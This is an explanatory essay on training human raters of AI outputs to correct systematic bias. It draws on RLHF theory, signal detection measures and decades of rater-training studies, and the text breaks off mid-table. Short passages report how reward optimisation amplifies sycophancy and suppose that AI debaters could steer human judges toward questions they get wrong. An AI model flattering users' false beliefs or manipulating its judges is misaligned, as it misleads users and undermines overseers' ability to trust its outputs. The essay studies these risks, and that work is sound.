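# Training human evaluators to correct their systematic errors when judging AI outputs

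## Biased judgement and lack of skill in people who rate AI outputs

Developers of AI models rely on people, called evaluators or raters, to judge what the models produce. An evaluator reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and then scores it, compares it with another or checks it for mistakes. Developers use these judgements to train new models and test finished ones. Some of the errors evaluators make are systematic, meaning they lean the same way each time. The everyday word for such an error is bias. For example, a rater may pass nearly everything, favour the longer of two answers, or trust an answer because it is confidently worded.

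Raters can also make mistakes because they lack skill. Someone who has never written software cannot tell working code from broken code by reading it, however fair-minded they are, and an hour of instruction will not change that. But an hour might be enough to teach an experienced programmer not to approve bad code just because its comments are neat. Researchers have tested short, targeted instruction on several kinds of judges. We can tell from their results whether it removes a bias without changing ability only if they measured the two separately.

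*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic human error in a training signal. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) points out that developers seldom treat human ratings as measurements with systematic error, although some raters score everything low and others cluster their scores in the middle of the scale.

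### From comparisons to a trained model

Human judgement enters a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would tend to choose. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

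During that last stage the reward model takes the raters' place, so a lean in the comparisons carries over into everything it scores. The usual formula for fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the difference between two rewards to the chance that raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that raters will choose either one. If raters choose confident answers over equally good hedged ones 62% of the time, the model fits that pattern by giving the confident answers about 0.5 more reward.

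Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a gap affects a model during optimisation. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but their basic result holds for any feature of an answer. They assumed unlimited comparison data, which removes random noise, and the raters' lean still passed into the reward. Under the standard training objective, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its original probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for it. Suppose a model originally gives a confident answer half the time, and confident answers receive 0.5 more reward. The trained model gives confident answers 62% of the time at β = 1, the same as the raters' lean, and 88% of the time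 at β = 4.

In this analysis, raters' lean is an average of log-odds, so it can go against the majority of comparisons. A few pairs in which almost every rater prefers the correction can outweigh many in which raters mildly favour agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the tilt toward agreeing with users' mistakes in existing reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers received the higher average reward. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on the prompts with that tilt and less common on the others. The experiment is good evidence that selecting answers by reward amplifies the tilt. It is weaker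 evidence about where the tilt came from, since a reward model can misjudge answers for reasons unrelated to its raters.

AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, and in mathematics or programming a program can often check the answer directly. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still need to write benchmarks and their correct answers. He also warns that common rater biases pass easily into the final model.

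### Ratings as test results

People also use this kind of comparison to find out which of two models is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that these votes feed a widely cited leaderboard and that buyers use such leaderboards to choose a model.

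If the raters who supply training data like a confident tone, and the raters who test the finished model like it too, the model will do well on the test partly because of this shared bias. Readers can't detect the bias from the test result.

### Random and systematic error

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which random error varies unpredictably from item to item and pushes labels in no particular direction, while systematic error departs from the truth in a consistent and predictable way. Averaging over many raters reduces random error but not systematic error.

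Suppose a plainly written answer to a question deserves 6.5 on a ten-point scale, and a confidently worded answer to the same question deserves 6.0. Each rater's scores differ from the deserved ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, independent across raters and answers. A single rater will then score the plain answer higher only 57% of the time. If 100 raters score both answers, the plain answer will have the higher average 96% of the time.

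If every rater now adds one point for the confident tone, the confident answer's expected score rises to 7.0, and a single rater puts it ahead 57% of the time. With 100 raters it comes out ahead 96% of the time, so the larger panel gives the wrong result more reliably. Irving and Askell (2019) note the same danger in majority voting in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones, but it can also make weakly bad judgements worse.

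*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this reasoning to the people who label training data. If stress or fatigue shifts each rater's preferences independently, and the shifts centre on a stable preference, they behave like extra noise and average out as the data grow. If working conditions shift most raters' preferences the same way for months, the effect does not average out, even when no rater sees another's labels. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because it leaves fewer independent judgements in the data than the number of labels suggests. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not yet measure how large such shifts are.

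Agreement between raters does not rule out bias, because raters who share a bias can agree closely. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes this point about people who label online comments. If a few raters in the example above had ignored tone, a quality check that discards people who disagree with the majority would have been more likely to discard them than the rest.

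*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses debate, a proposed safety method in which AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. According to Irving, if the judge's answers are noisy, asking the same question many times is enough. Repetition doesn't help when the judge is systematically wrong about a question, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

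Voters on Arena became harder to satisfy over time, and because they shared this shift, averaging over a million votes did not remove it. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% across all these votes, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month even within the votes of the same visitor. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes, so the voters' ranking of the models did not change.

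General harshness of this sort has little effect on comparisons between two answers, since it lowers both ratings equally. It distorts absolute verdicts, such as scores out of ten or a thumbs-up, especially when developers compare verdicts from different months. A bias towards confident tone also distorts comparisons. When only one answer has that tone, the bias favours it, and the error enters the win or loss that developers use to train the reward model.

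### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the senses, gives a way to measure bias and ability separately. Suppose a rater reads answers one at a time and flags each as flawed or passes it. Flagging a flawed answer is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a sound answer is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of flawed answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound answers flagged.

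In the model that *Beyond detection rate* sets out, each item produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, here the evidence that the answer is flawed. Flawed answers produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound answers look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The rater flags an answer whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe the rater:

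d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the flawed and sound groups, in units of their spread. At a d′ of zero, the rater cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. When the groups are equal in size, a rater with a d′ of 1 can judge at most 69% of outputs correctly, rising to 84% at a d′ of 2 and 93% at a d′ of 3. The criterion, c, is the position of the rater's threshold for flagging an output, relative to the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means the rater needs a lot of evidence before flagging an output, a negative c means the rater flags readily, and a c of zero means the rater leans neither way.

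*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust their criterion (c) to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. Raters who are told that a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a false alarm can choose to flag more often right away, without getting any better at detecting flaws. This is one reason to expect that brief instruction could shift c more easily than sensitivity (d′).

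A single accuracy figure mixes biased judgement with lack of skill. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with language models as the judges. On a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when, and only when, it should, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when the task required it, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models were about equally good at distinguishing tasks that needed the tool from tasks that didn't, but they needed opposite corrections. Two human raters with the same accuracy can differ in the same way.

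### A gain in accuracy with no gain in skill

The table shows results for an invented rater who judges 100 flawed and 100 sound answers before a training session and a comparable set afterwards. The last row shows a different outcome for contrast.

| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 65% |
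| After training | 60 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 69% |
| If skill had grown instead | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 75% |

Before training, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Their difference gives a d′ of about 1.03, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of 0.77. After training, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.22) is −0.772, so d′ is still about 1.03 and only the bias has changed, with c falling to 0.26. The rater catches 20 more flawed answers but also wrongly flags 12 more sound ones, as expected when the threshold drops and the evidence is no clearer. In the last row, the rater catches the same 60 flawed answers without the extra false alarms, so d′ rises.

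With a d′ of 1.03 and equal numbers of flawed and sound answers, even a criterion of exactly zero yields just under 70% correct. This rater has almost reached that limit, so further progress would require greater skill at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

Whether the shift helps depends on the proportion of flawed answers. With the same hit and false-alarm rates but only 10 flawed answers in 200, accuracy falls from 87.5% before training to about 77% afterwards, because the higher false-alarm rate now applies to 190 sound answers. A criterion of zero is best only when flawed and sound answers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A developer screening for rare but dangerous outputs may want raters to lean towards flagging and accept the false alarms.

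The formulas also assume that the evidence from flawed answers is as spread out as the evidence from sound ones, which is often false. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compares the usual d′ with a measure that drops this assumption, across 11 datasets from visual detection tasks. The usual d′ averaged 1.85 and the alternative 1.36, and the overestimate was larger for people with stricter criteria. Training that relaxes a strict criterion could therefore lower the usual d′ even if the rater has lost no skill. Researchers can guard against this by asking raters how sure they are of each verdict, which gives information about the spread that a yes or no alone lacks.

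### A misleading cue that looks like incompetence

In the example above, the rater had the same bias for every answer. Many biases instead depend on a cue, which is a feature of the answer that should not affect the judgement. Suppose another rater gives confident answers the benefit of the doubt and is suspicious of hedged ones. d′ is 1.5 for both kinds of answer, but c is +0.75 for confident answers and −0.75 for hedged ones. The rater is equally good at telling sound from flawed answers within each tone but applies a different threshold to each. Suppose also that 80% of the flawed answers are confident, compared with 20% of the sound ones.

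| | Confident | Hedged | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 400 of 800 | 187 of 200 | 587 of 1,000 |
| Sound answers flagged | 13 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 413 of 1,000 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| c | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

An analyst who looked only at the right-hand column would wrongly conclude that the rater has very little ability and no bias. The rater is lenient where most of the flaws are and harsh where most of the sound answers are. These opposite biases cancel out in the pooled criterion but greatly reduce the pooled sensitivity.

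If training then brings both criteria to zero, the rater flags 773 of the 1,000 flawed answers and 227 of the 1,000 sound ones. Accuracy rises from 59% to 77%, and pooled d′ rises from 0.44 to 1.5. The rater's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with the same tone has not changed, so a pooled gain in d′ does not prove new skill.

The size and direction of the distortion depend on how the cue correlates with quality. If confident and hedged answers were equally common among the flawed and the sound, the untrained rater's pooled d′ would be 1.15, still below the true 1.5. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* reports, more generally, that the usual methods underestimate sensitivity when a person's criterion varies from trial to trial. If 80% of the sound answers were confident but only 20% of the flawed ones were, the rater's bias towards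 confident answers would favour the sound ones, and pooled d′ would be 2.04. Removing the bias would then lower the figure to 1.5, so a successful correction would appear to have made the rater worse.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a session that taught analysts to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, a clear improvement, and their criterion shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated. Either sharper perception or learning to discount a cue that had previously misled them would produce this pattern. Measuring d′ separately for images with and without the cue would distinguish the two explanations.

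Correcting a cue bias is useful to a developer, whatever the improvement is called, because the invented rater made far fewer mistakes afterwards. But the difference between reducing bias and improving skill matters for predicting how the rater will do on other comparisons. When two answers have the same confident tone and one contains a subtle error, the trained rater is no better at telling them apart than before the course.

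### What a fair test of training needs

The two examples and the Arena votes suggest that researchers should test a training course for evaluators by randomly assigning raters to the course or to a control group that spends the same time on something else. Without a control group, they cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of practice, or from changes that would have happened anyway. On Arena, in fourteen pairs of unchanged models that visitors judged often in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, although nobody had trained the voters. Anyone running a before-and-after study over that period could have mistaken such a change for an effect of the course.

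Researchers also need an independent record of which items are flawed, because they cannot calculate d′ or c without one. But human judgement matters most where no such record is available. In its agenda, the AI Security Institute assumes that the model under training knows more than its raters, and that each output has a true quality even if nobody can see it immediately. To get around this problem, Irving and Askell suggest beginning with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. They add that the false answers must be plausible, and that the set-up must not contain "tells", incidental signs of deception that would be missing in real use. Raters who learn to spot tells will look skilled in the laboratory but not in real use.

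The test needs both sound and flawed items. If it had contained only flawed answers, the rater in the first example would have gone from 40% to 60% correct, but a rater could get the same result by flagging more answers whether or not they were flawed. The balance of the training material matters for the same reason. The intelligence analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones during their session, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ and c were reported for this reason, and the small change in c suggests that the imbalance was not the main cause of their gain.

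The misleading cue has to vary independently of quality, which means using equal numbers of confident flawed answers, confident sound ones, hedged flawed ones and hedged sound ones, and calculating d′ and c separately for each tone. Otherwise a crude course can look excellent. Suppose a trainer just tells raters to distrust confident answers, so that the leans in the second example swap to −0.75 for confident answers and +0.75 for hedged ones. On the original mix, where most flawed answers are confident, pooled d′ rises from 0.44 to 2.04, higher than the 1.5 of an unbiased rater. Separate figures for each tone would show that the raters had replaced one bias with its opposite.

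Dong and colleagues built their test of language models on a similar principle. Each block of four questions pairs two tools with two situations, so that each tool helps in one and does harm in the other. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously wet one. A model that answers yes whenever it recognises a useful appliance gets half the questions wrong. The equivalent for human raters is to write a sound answer and a flawed answer, each in both tones. The image study applied the principle less fully, by choosing real training images with compression and focus defects to teach the analysts that a visible defect does not prove an image artificial.

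Researchers also need enough data to claim that training left raters' skill unchanged. If a rater judges 100 flawed and 100 sound answers in each session, the 95% margin of error on the change in that rater's d′ is roughly ±0.56, which could hide a considerable gain or loss. Researchers therefore need many raters, and they should report a confidence interval for the change, because a statistically insignificant difference is weak evidence of no difference when the interval is wide.

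Finally, the test should come after a delay and use new material. Raters who have just been warned about confident answers will remember the warning for the next hour, but developers need the correction to last through weeks of work. New material shows whether the effect transfers to other subjects. Irving and Askell regard transfer as essential, because without it, success on checkable questions gives little reason to trust the same judges on questions that nobody can check. In the later post on debate, Irving describes a harder version of the problem, in which people are wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, but AI models trained to win debates could steer them towards those questions. Ideally, a delayed test would include answers from a model that has already learned what these raters like.

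## Training managers to avoid rating errors

Companies use managers' scores of their staff to decide pay and promotions. Industrial psychologists realised that these scores contain systematic errors, and by the 1950s they were running experiments to see whether training could remove them. The managers' task is similar to scoring an AI model's answer separately for accuracy and clarity.

The psychologists concentrated on two errors, halo and leniency. A rater shows halo when one general impression influences the scores on separate qualities and makes them similar. A lenient rater gives scores that are too high overall. Thorndike (1920) described halo in two large corporations' ratings of their employees. Scores for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were so highly and evenly correlated that the raters had apparently judged each employee as good or inferior in general.

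Researchers need to know how good the employees really were to show either error, and they usually had no record of that. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of measuring halo and three of measuring leniency. By far the most common test for leniency compared a rater's average score with the midpoint of the scale. On that test, a manager who correctly gives an excellent team high scores looks lenient. One of the halo measures had a similar fault. If an employee was about equally good at every skill, it counted the rater's similar scores as an error.

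### A nine-hour workshop

In rater error training, trainers name the common errors, give examples and tell raters to avoid them. Early experiments suggested that raters needed more than a warning. In 1952 Levine and Butler worked with supervisors who overrated staff in the higher job grades and underrated those in the lower ones. A lecture on rating technique did not change the ratings, but a group discussion that ended in a joint decision did.

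*Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975) describes that study and reports a new one. The researchers randomly assigned 60 managers in a large corporation to a workshop, a group discussion or no training, 20 to each. In the nine-hour workshop, managers watched videotapes of another manager misjudging a job candidate. They rated the candidate themselves, guessed the other manager's rating, and discussed the reasons for both. Managers in the six-hour discussion group heard definitions of the same errors and shared examples from their own lives, but did not practise rating anyone.

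Six months later, all 60 managers rated candidates on new tapes. For each error, half of each group saw one version of a candidate and half saw another that differed in something that should not have affected the rating. In the test for contrast effects, for example, the same average applicant appeared after either a strong applicant or a weak one. The table shows the gap between the two versions' average ratings on a nine-point scale, so an unbiased group would have a gap of about zero.

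| What differed between the versions | No training | Discussion | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak applicant shown beforehand | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Candidate's social background and attitudes | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Good or bad information on other qualities (halo) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Order of good and bad answers | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Untrained managers showed three of the four errors. The workshop group showed none that reached statistical significance, and the discussion group showed one that, oddly, the untrained managers did not. After talking about the danger of relying on first impressions, the discussion group gave too much weight to the candidate's last answers. Latham and colleagues suggest that these managers thought the error too obvious to need discussion and then overcorrected for it.

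The results are less conclusive than "none of the errors" suggests, because only ten managers in each group saw each version. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the workshop group's gap for contrast effects was 3.4 points smaller than the untrained group's, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. Its gap for background and attitudes was 1.5 points smaller, with a margin of about 2.8, so that difference could be due to chance. The halo result was also not statistically significant.

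The paired versions let researchers detect a bias without knowing what rating the candidate deserved, since the deserved rating was the same in both. But researchers can't use them to detect inaccuracy, because a manager who gave every candidate a five would pass all four tests.

### Ratings checked against true scores

To measure accuracy, researchers needed performances whose quality they already knew. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors in the Judgment of Human Performance* (Borman, 1977) describes a set of videotapes that fourteen experts rated to provide a standard. The tapes that later studies used most show managers talking with a problem subordinate. Borman first drew up a profile of intended scores for each manager, such as 6 out of 7 for structuring the interview and 3.5 for developing the subordinate. Writers turned each profile into a script of five to nine minutes,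 and actors performed it. The experts studied the scripts, watched the tapes and rated every skill. They agreed closely, and their average ratings became the "true scores". These averages also correlated strongly with the intended scores, which makes it less likely that they merely reflected a bias the experts shared.

Borman had already looked at accuracy in *Effects of Instructions to Avoid Halo Error* (1975). Ninety low- and middle-level managers heard a lecture lasting a few minutes that defined halo and told them not to cluster their scores. Halo fell, but the validity of the ratings showed no clear trend. This was a weak test of validity, however, because the standard was the managers' own average ratings from before the lecture.

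Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, repeated the test with expert true scores and a fuller course adapted from Latham and colleagues' workshop. He randomly assigned 123 students to training or no training and to one of five rating forms. The students then rated videotaped performances in two jobs. Training significantly reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs. It did not improve accuracy.

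*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training on the Accuracy of Performance Appraisals* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes a 1980 study by Bernardin and Pence in which students who had received error training rated less accurately than students who had received none. Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy by how far the students' ratings were from target scores that a separate group had supplied.

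These experiments did not test whether a different course of the same length would have done better. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested this by randomly assigning 108 students in equal numbers to error training, accuracy training, a mixture of both, or no training. Each course lasted about 90 minutes and gave students practice on the same two tapes, with feedback. The error course taught students about faulty scoring patterns, and the accuracy course taught them what each score on the scale meant. All the students then rated six other managers on five skills, using seven-point scales.

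| Training | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores | Excess halo | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | +0.27 |
| Error | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Excess halo is how much more strongly a group's scores for different skills correlated with each other than the true scores did, on a transformed correlation scale. Leniency is the average number of points by which ratings exceeded the true scores. Error training removed almost all the excess halo, but it did not reduce leniency or bring ratings significantly closer to the true scores than those of untrained students. It did improve the correlation with the true scores, which reflects how well students ranked the six managers on each skill. Accuracy training left most of the excess halo but produced the best ratings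 on both measures of accuracy, closeness to the true scores and correlation with them.

### How spreading out scores adds error

Bernardin and Pence proposed that error training teaches a new response habit. Raters learn that good ratings include few high scores and vary widely between qualities, and they produce ratings that fit this pattern. This lowers the usual measures of leniency and halo whether or not the raters judge more accurately.

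The habit does harm when high or similar scores are correct. Companies try to hire good people, and weak employees often leave, so a workforce may well be better than the midpoint of the scale. A rater who marks everyone down to avoid leniency hides how good the best employees are. Qualities can also go together. For example, a manager who prepares well for an interview may also control it better. Raters who force these scores apart remove a true correlation along with any halo.

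The manager on one of the two practice tapes in Pulakos's experiment was poor at everything, with true scores of 2.79 for structuring the interview, 1.50 for rapport, 2.07 for resolving conflict, 2.71 for developing the subordinate and 2.29 for motivating him. Yet the script for the error course had the trainer tell students that "people are not typically all good or all bad".

Suppose a rater gives this manager a 2 for every skill. The scores show as much halo as possible, but they differ from the true scores by only 0.47 points on average. After error training, the rater keeps the same average but spreads the scores out as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The table compares this result with the result for a manager from the test tapes whose skills were uneven, with true scores of 6.92, 3.26, 5.62, 3.38 and 4.62. The rater gives that manager a 5 for every skill before training, and 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 after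 it.

| How the rater assigns the scores | Distance from truth, uniformly weak manager | Distance from truth, uneven manager |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every skill | 0.47 | 1.26 |
| Spread out at random | 0.89 | 1.42 |
| Spread out in the right order | 0.47 | 0.61 |

If the rater cannot tell which skills were better, spreading the scores out nearly doubles the error for the weak manager and somewhat increases it for the uneven one. If the rater knows the right order, spreading the scores out greatly reduces the error for the uneven manager but does not reduce it for the weak one, because the weak manager's true scores are so close together. A warning about halo does not tell the rater the right order. A measure of halo based on the spread of the scores would be the same whether they were arranged randomly or correctly.

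This may explain why error training did so little for accuracy in Pulakos's experiment even though it brought halo down to almost the true level. The students' scores varied by about the right amount, but not always in the right places. Most of the managers on the test tapes were also better at some skills than others, which favours raters who spread their scores. Spreading scores would probably harm accuracy more in a workplace where people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others.

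Pulakos suggested another mechanism, that raters who watch their own scores for errors pay less attention to the person they are rating. In the group that took both courses, several students said they deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate a manager more uniformly. That group's scores also correlated significantly less with the true scores than did those of students who took only the accuracy course. But the combined course covered twice as much material in the same 90 minutes, so its students may have had too much to absorb.

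### Frame-of-reference training

Pulakos's accuracy course was an early version of frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley had proposed in 1981. This training gives raters a shared standard of what each score means. The trainer first explains that a job consists of separate parts and that raters should judge each part by what the person does. The trainer then gives raters the scales they will use, defines each quality, and goes through examples of behaviour at each level. On the rapport scale, for instance, a manager who discusses the subordinate's problems candidly but supportively belongs near the top, and one who is inappropriately blunt belongs near the bottom.

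Next, the raters watch a practice tape and score it. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a flipchart and asks which behaviours led to them. The group then compares those behaviours with the descriptions on the scale. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) describes a version in which the trainer also tells raters which score was correct. The group then repeats the exercise with another tape.

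Later experiments mostly confirmed that this kind of training improves accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled studies of four kinds of rater training and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. A gain of that size would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, found a smaller average gain of 0.50 standard deviations, which lowers that share to about 69%. The later estimate is the better guide because it is based on more than four times as many studies.

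Some of that gain may come from practice rather than from the standard itself. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) points out that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for a course to look effective. When McCusker and Hauenstein separated the components of the training, they found that practicing rating repeatedly improved accuracy.

The method also does not work everywhere. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for such basic tasks, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

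### Removing a bias or teaching a standard

In Pulakos's 1983 study, accuracy training appears to have both corrected a bias and improved raters' ability to tell managers apart. Ratings on a seven-point scale do not yield d′ and c directly, but the average overshoot is roughly comparable to the criterion (c), and the correlation with true scores to sensitivity (d′). Training reduced the overshoot from about a quarter of a point to zero. It also raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.84, which lowering every score by the same amount could not have done.

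Stamoulis measured several components of rating accuracy separately. Frame-of-reference training improved raters' judgement of which people did better overall, which skills were generally stronger, and where each person's particular strengths lay. It did not improve the accuracy of the overall level of scores, the component most closely related to leniency.

Training may improve ratings by teaching raters where behaviour belongs on the scale, rather than by making them more perceptive. Two findings from Pulakos support this explanation. In her 1983 experiment, accuracy training brought scores closer to the truth on only three of the five skills, which she thought the scale described more concretely than the other two. In her 1984 experiment, 144 students rated either how well a manager had performed or how often the manager had done particular things. Training in levels of performance improved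 the accuracy of the first kind of rating but not the second. If the training had made the students more observant in general, it should have improved both.

Bernardin and Buckley designed the method for raters whose personal standards differ from the organisation's. If the training works by getting these raters to adopt the organisation's standards, they should gain more from it than raters who already share them. Stamoulis tested this and did not find the expected difference in accuracy. This account of how the training works may be wrong, or most raters may have had something to learn about what the scores meant.

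Another dissertation, Edmonds's *The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation* (1984), tried to separate training's effect on raters' ability from its effect on their motivation. Edmonds found no effect on accuracy and concluded that brief training does not easily change rating ability. This is compatible with the success of frame-of-reference training if that method mainly teaches raters about a scale, which people can learn in 90 minutes.

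A course that trains raters on practice examples needs someone who knows the right scores. An AI developer can supply those scores for questions with established answers, and can teach evaluators what a "4 for clarity" means by showing them examples. But if the experts who set the scores are wrong about a question, the course would teach their error to every evaluator.

### Replies on behalf of error training

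Many of the comparisons in which error training did worse were unfair. Stamoulis notes that in several experiments only the frame-of-reference group practised and received feedback, and that in one of them its course appears to have lasted 30 minutes, compared with 15 for error training. This objection does not apply to Pulakos, who gave both courses the same time, tapes and amount of practice and still found that accuracy training worked better.

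Error training also has some support from Pulakos's experiment, where it improved the correlation, and so the ranking, compared with no training. The ranking matters more than the exact scores if a company only wants to know which of its managers handles conflict best. Accuracy training improved the ranking more, however, so this is an argument for error training only where nobody can supply a standard.

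The best defence of this training comes from the original workshop. Latham and colleagues checked whether managers gave the same applicant the same rating after a strong candidate as after a weak one, rather than how scattered or low their scores were. The trained managers passed that test six months later. The harm in later studies is consistent with a different kind of instruction, which told raters what a good set of scores should look like. Evaluators of AI answers can be taught to ignore length, a feature that should not count. If they are instead taught never to give the same score for accuracy and clarity, they are following a rule about the scores themselves and will change matching scores that were right.

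## One-session training against cognitive biases

Latham and colleagues' workshop taught managers to avoid errors in a task they already did at work. Other psychologists have tried to reduce people's cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning, with a single training session unrelated to their jobs. One such bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An evaluator with this bias who thinks an AI model's answer looks right may search only for reasons to approve it. If one session could reduce the bias in any setting, developers would not need a separate course for every kind of output.

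Early training against cognitive biases often failed to carry over to unfamiliar problems, unless it was as long as a statistics course or people knew they were being tested. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, later chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts and paid researchers to develop new training against them.

### A video and a computer game

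Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. They ran two experiments, each with its own video and game. The first experiment covered three biases:

- confirmation bias
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better
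- the bias blind spot, which is believing oneself less biased than one's peers

The second experiment covered the other three:

- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first number or idea one meets
- social projection, which is assuming that other people think and feel as one does
- over-reliance on representativeness, which is judging how likely something is by how typical it looks

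In the videos, a narrator defines each bias, actors demonstrate it, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid it, such as considering other explanations. In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The player must make decisions on limited evidence, and the designers wrote some of them to bring out the biases.

A review follows each of the game's three levels. Experts explain the biases with real-life examples. Players estimate how biased they have just been, see how biased their decisions actually were, and work through practice problems with immediate feedback. In one problem, a cake has turned out well after the cook replaced the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the player must find out whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to put the sugar back and leave everything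 else the same, rather than give in to the temptation to bake another cake with honey. Only the cake with sugar could show that the honey made no difference. The second game had a similar structure, but players who kept giving biased answers received extra practice problems, up to 16 in all.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to the game or the video and tested them before the training, immediately after it and again 8 or 12 weeks later, using different questions each time. Scores for each bias ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased). In each experiment, about 240 people finished the laboratory session, and about four-fifths of them also took the later test. The table shows how far the average score for the three biases fell from its starting level.

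| Biases | Game, immediately | Game, later | Video, immediately | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, attribution error, blind spot (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, projection, representativeness (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

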